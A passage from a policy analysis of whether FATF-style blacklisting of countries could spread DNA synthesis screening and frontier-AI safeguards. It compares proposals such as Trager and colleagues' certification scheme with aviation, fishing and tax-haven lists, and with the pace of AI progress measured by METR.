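Trager and colleagues also sketch what a country would have to do to be certified. It would license powerful models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Developers would submit details of a model before building it, and they or an outside tester would examine its risks to society. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers and report customers training powerful models.

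Trager and colleagues, for example, would require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. They expected regulators to change the figure as developers learned to do more with less computing. A computing limit would be a crude test for biology, because a specialised model may be far smaller than a chatbot and still need controls. Synthesis screening would need its own standard, which the plan does not include.

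International inspectors could learn a company's secrets and pass them to a rival government, which is a major reason to leave inspections to national regulators. The organisation could also accept a standard from a government without hearing the full technical reasons for it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, sometimes accepts intelligence without learning its source. This would also suit biology, because a detailed account of how a model failed a test could be dangerous.

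Small states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of building an expert agency. They could also get training. After an aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, for example, experts from four countries helped train officials there.

The plan would also address some of the complaints about who has a vote at the FATF. It would reserve seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, but other states would also be represented. Trager and colleagues think a small group could start the organisation and expand it later, as happened with the FATF. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say that even a few major countries in partial agreement might be enough to begin.

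### Other proposals to copy the FATF

*The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, by Shankar of the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, draws more on the FATF's network than on its lists. In May 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI that October. China was not involved, but Shankar points out that the FATF also began with the G7 and later admitted China. He compares the new government institutes that test AI to the financial intelligence units that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and suggests that regional bodies adapt the rules to local risks.

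Shankar doubts that listing would transfer easily. He suggests that governments might limit a risky country's access to advanced AI or to the cloud computing that runs it, but only after the G7 had brought its own policies closer together. Such limits would hurt a country that rents its AI from abroad much more than one with its own models and data centres.

Shlomit Wagman led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the FATF's risk group. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, came from state programmes with facilities that inspectors could identify.

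Under her proposal, governments would agree on broad aims and then on criteria for judging results. Panels of public- and private-sector experts would assess companies and states. Those that met the criteria would gain market access and cooperation, while the others would face rising costs. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential, but that a wider group, such as the G20, would have to apply the pressure.

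Wagman, who helped write the FATF's rules on crypto-assets, notes that more than 120 countries have adopted them. The rules date only from 2018 and 2019, which supports her claim that the FATF can spread a new rule quickly. But compliance has again lagged behind adoption. When the FATF reviewed 130 jurisdictions in 2024, about three-quarters were still only partially compliant or non-compliant with its crypto standard.

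In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies met the G7 leaders at Evian in France, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges the G7 to agree, provided that governments and civil society take part and the rules are enforceable. It cites FATF blacklisting as a precedent, but most of the rules it calls for concern competition and access to computing power, so it supports the method without arguing for its use on biology.

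Another proposal that summer, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), would have an industry body regulate American AI companies under federal supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers. The body would have no authority over developers abroad, but in a system that rates countries, the United States could use it to meet the common standard.

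### How the FATF took on new subjects

All these proposals would need a new body or a much stronger G7 process. Governments could instead extend the rules of the FATF, which already has evaluators, regional bodies and a list that finance ministries fear. Its members have extended the rules to large new subjects three times since 2001 without signing a treaty.

The task force's members added terrorist financing first. In October 2001, about seven weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, they adopted eight special recommendations at an emergency Plenary, and they added a ninth in 2004. They were building on existing law, since the UN already had a convention against terrorist financing and the Security Council had just ordered all states to make it a crime.

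Members next added proliferation financing to the mandate, in 2008. In 2012 they rewrote all the rules as a single set of 40, including a new Recommendation 7 on sanctions against people and companies involved in weapons programmes. In 2018 and 2019 they extended Recommendation 15 to businesses that exchange or hold crypto-assets. These businesses now have to register or get a licence, identify their customers and pass on details of who is sending and receiving money.

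Each time, members agreed on new text and evaluators then began rating countries on it. DNA makers could come under the rules the same way crypto businesses did. But all three additions were about money, unlike screening DNA orders or testing an AI model. The FATF's recent work on AI is also limited to finance. According to the FATF, its Plenary approved a study in October 2025 of how criminals could exploit AI, for example by using deepfakes for fraud.

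### The limits of the FATF's weapons rules

The FATF's working definition of proliferation financing covers money for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the binding duties are much narrower. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations named in the Security Council's sanctions against weapons programmes, which in practice means the sanctions on North Korea and Iran. Since 2020 countries and banks have also had to assess the risk of proliferation financing, but the FATF defines that risk as "strictly and only" the risk that someone will break or evade those sanctions.

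Suppose a man with no link to either country uses his own savings to buy laboratory equipment for a biological weapon. He is on no sanctions list, so Recommendation 7 does not require his bank to do anything. If he belongs to a terrorist group, the rules on terrorist financing may apply. Otherwise the FATF's weapons rules barely cover him, even though much of the worry about AI and biology is about people like him.

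Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already imposes a broader legal duty. It obliges every state to prohibit private groups and individuals from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from financing such efforts. It also requires controls on related materials. The FATF could base a wider rule on this resolution, much as it based its terrorist financing rules on UN law. The resolution doesn't mention AI, so members would still have to agree on which safeguards it implied.

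### What an extended rule could look like

Synthesis screening would fit the FATF's system well, because the new American policy gives DNA makers much the same duties as the Recommendations give banks. The main difference is that DNA makers check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, while banks check names against sanctions lists. An evaluator who can check whether a government supervises casinos could examine much of a country's synthesis screening, with a biologist's help on the sequences.

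Testing AI models has a weaker parallel in the FATF's rules. Recommendation 15 asks banks to assess the money-laundering risks of a new product before they launch it. Assessing what an AI model could teach someone about biology requires different expertise, which few of the finance ministries and regulators that run the FATF have on staff.

A new Recommendation would also have little effect on listing under the present tests. If a country failed Recommendation 7 completely and got the lowest effectiveness rating for proliferation financing, those two ratings alone would not send it to review. Nor would failing a single new rule on biology. Even adding the rule to the six core Recommendations would not be enough, because the relevant test requires poor ratings on at least three of them. Members would need to create a separate test for biology or be willing to nominate countries for review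 on that ground.

The FATF is therefore better suited to DNA makers, and a new organisation to AI developers. Governments could use both, so a country might pass on one and fail on the other. The FATF could probably start sooner, since a screening standard and a worldwide network of evaluators already exist. But all its members would first have to agree that safety checks on DNA orders belong in a body for financial crime.

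## Would listing work for AI and biology?

Listing could probably help spread synthesis screening. Assessors have an international standard to start from, and the American market is large enough that many foreign DNA makers have a reason to follow its rules. AI models are a much worse fit. Governments haven't agreed on how to judge a model's safety, most of the leading developers are in two countries that would be very hard to list, and people can keep using a model they have downloaded even if its home country later changes the law.

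### A standard that outsiders can check

FATF assessors interview officials and read files, but they don't pose as customers. Assessors of synthesis screening could place trial orders with a country's DNA makers, much as the American government plans to do with its suppliers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that by 2030, 90 percent of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in such tests.

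The existing standard, ISO 20688-2, covers what companies should do. Governments would still have to agree on their own duties, such as how often to inspect suppliers and how to punish those that fail. They would also need a common list of dangerous sequences. According to NTI, a US agency will maintain the list used under the new American policy, and other governments may not accept its choices. But these are ordinary subjects for negotiation, and the FATF settled similar ones.

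Governments are much further from a common standard for AI models. A guide for developers' staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covers separate safety rules from California, New York, Illinois and the EU. A listing body would have to choose among these or write its own.

Researchers have tried to grade countries' AI rules from outside. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does so partly through public searches. In its category for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, a country can reach the third of five tiers just by having a policy specific to agents. The FATF's technical ratings also assess whether rules exist, but the FATF adds effectiveness ratings to assess whether they work.

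Outsiders also can't see every rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence because governments often don't publish their military rules, so a researcher can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. A listing body would have the same problem with military laboratories that use AI for biology.

Trager and colleagues, who proposed certifying countries, reply that some useful tests require little secret knowledge. An assessor doesn't need to know how a developer trained a model to check whether it gives instructions for terrorism. The FATF began with crude yes-or-no questionnaires and improved its method over more than a decade. That is a good reason to start with a simple standard for AI, but developers may change their models faster than governments can improve the tests.

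### What a listed country would lose

Grey-listing worries governments because nearly every country needs dollar payments, and a few governments regulate the banks that handle them. The table compares five things that could serve the same purpose as dollar payments in enforcing AI and biology safeguards.

| Possible lever | Who controls it | What freely downloadable models change |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mainly companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Training a leading model still takes many chips, but running a downloaded one takes far fewer |
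| Cloud computing | Mainly American companies outside China | A listed country can run a downloaded model on its own computers |
| Access to leading models | Developers in the United States and China | A listed country can switch to a downloadable model, often only months behind the leaders |
| DNA and the machines that make it | Suppliers in many countries, with the most in China | Nothing, because a model cannot supply physical DNA |
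| Access to export markets | Mainly the United States, the EU and China | Importers may not be able to tell which model helped to make a product |

A penalty can involve a different technology from the one that caused the problem. For example, the threat of losing AI chips might persuade a government that wants them to regulate its DNA makers. Trager and colleagues note that the supply chain for these chips is highly concentrated, which makes them the closest match to dollars as a source of leverage.

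But the United States already restricts chip exports for other reasons, including its rivalry with China, so Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips. A government could therefore spend years on reforms and still not get the chips, which weakens its reason to reform. The restrictions have also encouraged China to make its own chips, which it could eventually sell to listed countries.

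Exporters can refuse to ship chips, but they have little control over how customers use chips they already own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that many international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough for this purpose, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules in training.

Refusing a listed country access to leading models would inconvenience its businesses, but they could partly make up for the loss with downloadable models. The penalty would weaken each time a developer released a better downloadable model. Shutting the country's AI-made goods out of foreign markets could harm it more, but Trager and colleagues concede that governments find it harder to control software than physical products.

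Synthetic DNA is a more promising point of control because someone has to make and deliver it. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make pieces of DNA long enough to hold a gene. About 33 percent are in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. But AEI's opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* puts the US share of the synthesis market, by sales, at about 55 percent.

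The American government therefore has more influence over suppliers through their customers than through its control of production. IFP spoke to a German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American federal research grants. This is only one company, but it made the change without any action by the German government. According to AEI, a bill in the US Senate would go further and require every supplier that sells to American customers to carry out screening.

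Such a rule would have to apply to buyers as well as imports. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) points out that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. They could easily miss a small tube of DNA in the post. A university that could lose its funding has a stronger reason to check where the tube came from.

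### Companies with a legal reason to act

Banks watch the FATF's lists because the law already makes them responsible for checking risky customers. American universities now have a similar reason to be careful about where they buy DNA. NTI explains that under the November 2026 policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, and the government can punish breaches under its anti-fraud law. A university might save a little money by using an uncertified supplier but could lose its federal research funding, much as a bank risks a large fine by keeping a small, risky customer.

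But the policy certifies suppliers, not countries, so a university has no reason to look at a list of countries. Governments would have to connect the list to the policy, for example by requiring extra tests of any supplier based in a listed country. They might also decide they don't need the list, since they can judge each supplier directly.

Sellers of advanced chips already have to follow export controls, so governments could add a new list to the checks these companies make. AI developers may refuse customers in some countries for commercial or security reasons, but they have no general duty to treat a customer as riskier because the customer's government regulates AI badly.

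Trager and colleagues would create the missing duties by writing trade restrictions into national law. Until governments passed such laws, a new list would depend mostly on fear and reputation, and at first it would lack the belief in its power that the FATF built up over decades. Mehta and Hopkins favour a more direct route for synthesis screening, including purchasing rules for the US government and a larger industry of independent screening companies.

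### Agreement between the United States and China

According to Drezner's theory, a global standard needs enough agreement among the great powers. Trager and colleagues concede that these powers agree less on AI than on aviation, but point out that all five permanent members of the Security Council want to prevent global catastrophes and to keep smaller groups from threatening them, for instance with downloadable models.

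That common interest is especially strong in biology, because an epidemic started by a small group could spread to any of the five. China and the United States are also both parties to the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. But Chinese developers have released many of the best downloadable models and use them to compete with American companies. A rule against releasing the most dangerous models would hurt Chinese developers more than it would hurt an American developer that keeps its models private and sells access to them.

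IFP's figures show how much the success of synthesis screening depends on China. IFP and a biosecurity expert modelled how the risk falls as more suppliers screen. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent of suppliers made little difference, but the benefits rose rapidly once coverage passed 50 to 60 percent. IFP's target is more than 80 percent.

American and European suppliers together make up only 36 percent. If every supplier outside China screened, coverage would reach 67 percent, which would help but fall short of the target. Even mandatory screening in the United States, the EU and China would cover only about 70 percent, which is not quite enough.

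The gap is smaller in practice because some suppliers, including leading Chinese ones, already screen voluntarily. China could also pass its own screening law without submitting to anyone's list. A list would then be most useful for the remaining 30 percent of suppliers and for any country that tried to attract customers by not requiring screening.

A list would have no comparable role for AI models. Most of the leading developers are in the two countries that could best resist it. Pressure on a smaller country could stop developers from moving there to avoid regulation, but it would not affect the models people are most worried about.

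### Lists for airlines, fishing fleets and tax havens

Other lists give a better idea of how a lever other than banking might work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation regulators since the 1990s. If a regulator falls below international standards, airlines from its country can't add new flights to the United States, though they can normally keep existing ones.

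Several governments responded quickly. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India agreed to hire 75 more inspectors. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. These cases show that governments strengthened their regulators, but not that the ratings prevented crashes, because air travel was becoming safer in most of the world during these years.

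Thailand took more than nine years, from December 2015 to April 2025, to reverse the US downgrade of its aviation safety rating. Thai Airways had stopped flying to Los Angeles just before the downgrade, so the country had little to lose in the United States. Thailand took only about two years to clear a separate warning from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which had led Japan and South Korea to restrict new Thai flights. The reviews differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests a rating works best when a country needs the market it might lose.

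The EU uses coloured cards against illegal fishing under rules in force since 2010. A yellow card is a warning. A red card leads to a ban on imports of fish caught by the country's vessels. The EU is one of the world's largest seafood markets, and several exporters reformed quickly:

- South Korea lost its yellow card after 17 months, in April 2015.
- Thailand received a yellow card in April 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law, tracked its vessels and inspected them in port, and the EU withdrew the card in January 2019.
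- Sri Lanka received a red card in October 2014 and got rid of it in June 2016.

The cards were less effective elsewhere. Cambodia received a red card in 2014 and still had it a decade later. Vietnam received a yellow card in 2017 and still had it eight years later, although it exports a lot of seafood. As of 2025, the EU had never given China a card, though China has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet.

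The OECD had more trouble telling promises from results when it listed tax havens. It named 35 in 2000, and by 2009 none remained on its list of uncooperative havens. After the G20 threatened sanctions that year, a country could avoid the OECD's new lists by signing 12 agreements to exchange tax information. Some havens signed agreements with each other or with tiny economies, which did little to expose tax evaders. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman later found that many depositors had moved their money to havens with fewer agreements instead of bringing it home.

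The EU started its own tax list in December 2017 with 17 jurisdictions, then removed eight of them the next month after they promised to reform. It doesn't assess its own members for the list, though critics consider some of them tax havens.

An American law of 2010 applied stronger pressure. It threatened to withhold 30 percent of many payments from the United States to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and more than 100 governments made arrangements to comply. The United States has not joined the similar international system in which countries report this kind of information to each other.

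The fishing cards are the best model for synthesis screening. Governments could shut a country's DNA makers out of their markets until that country supervised them properly. The penalty would fall on the companies that needed to change, giving them a reason to ask for better regulation at home. It would not affect migrants' remittances or unrelated exporters, as grey-listing can.

AI models are harder to exclude than aircraft or fish, because people can copy a model across a border without anyone noticing. An aircraft has to land, and fish usually pass through a port. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which looks at the aviation and shipping bodies, also concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

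### Four years against a doubling time of 3.6 months

The FATF's process could be too slow for AI. A report reaches the Plenary, at the earliest, about seven months after the assessors' visit, and the observation period usually adds 12 months before any listing.

Twelve completed listings lasted a median of 30 months, which gives a rough idea of how long an action plan takes. The shortest, for Iceland and Malta, lasted 12 months, and the longest, for Pakistan, lasted 52. The others were for Mauritius, the United Arab Emirates, Côte d'Ivoire, Monaco, South Africa, Türkiye, Bulgaria, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The median is probably too short, because it leaves out countries that are still on the list. U4 says only that many countries leave within five years.

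METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The table shows what would happen if that pace continued during a FATF-style process.

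| Stage | Months | Running total | Doublings so far | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the visit to the Plenary | 7 | 7 | 1.9 | About 4 times |
| Observation period | 12 | 19 | 5.3 | About 39 times |
| Action plan | 30 | 49 | 13.6 | About 12,000 times |

The last figure is not a forecast, because nobody has evidence that the trend will continue that far. In November 2026, the best public models METR had measured had a horizon of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 12,000 gives more than 300,000 hours, or over 150 years of full-time work. The first 19 months are a safer guide. By the time a country was listed, the models could be very different from those its evaluators had examined.

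The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of 10 percent either way would put the four-year growth between about 5,000 and 36,000 times, still far too fast for a slow review to keep up with.

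It's less clear what this growth means for biology, because METR uses mostly software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to verify. In biology, laboratory experiments are often slow to produce an answer.

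Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with twice the time horizon is therefore not necessarily twice as useful to someone making a biological weapon.

Supporters of listing can point out that the FATF's first terrorist-financing rules took only weeks and Pakistan's 2018 listing took months. But the FATF's regular reviews are slow. Joint Groups meet with countries three times a year (FATF, 2025), so at METR's pace, AI's time horizon would more than double between meetings.

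A listing body could reduce the problem by judging a country's regulator instead of individual models. It could check whether the regulator has enough experts, tests new models before release and can change its rules within weeks. Trager and colleagues' plan depends on such rapid updates. Timing matters less for synthesis screening, since suppliers need to screen orders and customers however good AI becomes. They would still have to update their software as AI made it easier to design unfamiliar sequences.

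### How much one lapse matters

The FATF's system can fail often and still be worth having. If a bank misses one launderer, the harm is usually limited, and investigators may recover some of the money later. But one dangerous DNA order could contribute to an epidemic that crosses borders, and a country could not undo the damage by fixing its law afterwards.

This suggests that a single careless supplier could make everyone else's screening useless, but IFP disagrees. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio device that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. Someone trying to buy dangerous DNA would face a similar risk if they didn't know which suppliers screened orders and reported suspicious ones.

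The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a car thief has to avoid arrest repeatedly to make a living, whereas someone who wants to cause an epidemic may need to succeed only once and may not care about being caught afterwards. IFP's model allows for repeated attempts, and it shows large benefits only when many suppliers screen well. Coverage of 80 percent would therefore be valuable, but the remaining suppliers would still be dangerous.

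Public listing also conflicts with the need to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen. IFP opposes publishing the names of suppliers that screen, because attackers would then know which ones to avoid. A list of countries with poor screening could similarly help them choose where to buy. The damage might be small, since screening laws are already public and some suppliers in those countries screen voluntarily. A listing body could also name a country without publishing its test results, but the country would find secret results harder to challenge, and other governments would have less reason to trust them.

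Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory create another gap, because their owners don't have to order from a supplier. According to NTI, the new American policy requires these machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Other countries would need similar rules, or buyers could look for machines without the restriction.

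A single lapse matters even more for AI models. If a developer releases the files of a dangerous model, people can copy them within hours, and no government can recall every copy. A grey-listing 19 months later could improve the next developer's behaviour but wouldn't remove the first model. Trager and colleagues' plan suits this danger better than the FATF's method, because countries would have to show they could supervise developers before they were certified. It still couldn't deal with a model released from a country that had never joined.

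### Countries that did not write the rules

A new list would face many of the FATF's legitimacy problems if a few rich countries wrote the rules. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group of countries could start more quickly, but warn that it would have less legitimacy and that other countries might be less willing to comply. They therefore want all UN members to contribute to the organisation's design.

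Synthesis screening has an advantage over AI because its standard, ISO 20688-2, comes from the ISO, where national standards bodies from many countries vote. Some countries may not have had much influence over the standard, since writing technical standards takes experts and money, but a government that objected to it would have an established place to propose changes. There is no equivalent for AI models, so a body that adopted California's or the EU's rules would be asking other countries to accept laws they had no part in writing.

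Many governments may not need to be threatened with listing. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* finds that suppliers in low- and middle-income countries often have no duty to screen because governments there haven't yet considered the subject, rather than because they oppose it. Outsiders can identify the screening practices of only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. For governments that haven't considered screening, a model law, free software and trained inspectors would be a more sensible first step than a deadline.

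*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that an international body could help countries meet safety standards and so gain more access to advanced AI. It also notes that future rules might limit access where regulation is inadequate. Countries would be more likely to see this combination as a fair bargain if the help came before the limits.

Poor countries have a strong interest in preventing an epidemic. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of Covid vaccines. But a badly designed list could hurt them. If DNA suppliers reacted as some banks have, they might drop every customer in a listed country, and a laboratory in Nairobi might have to stop its malaria research because of its government's failure.

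Cheaper checks would make such blanket refusals less likely. IFP cites a study in which AI checked customers at least as accurately as a human reviewer, at a cost of $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04. A listing body could also require suppliers to consider each laboratory separately and let laboratories appeal refusals. The FATF asks banks not to drop whole countries, but a laboratory would need a right it could enforce.
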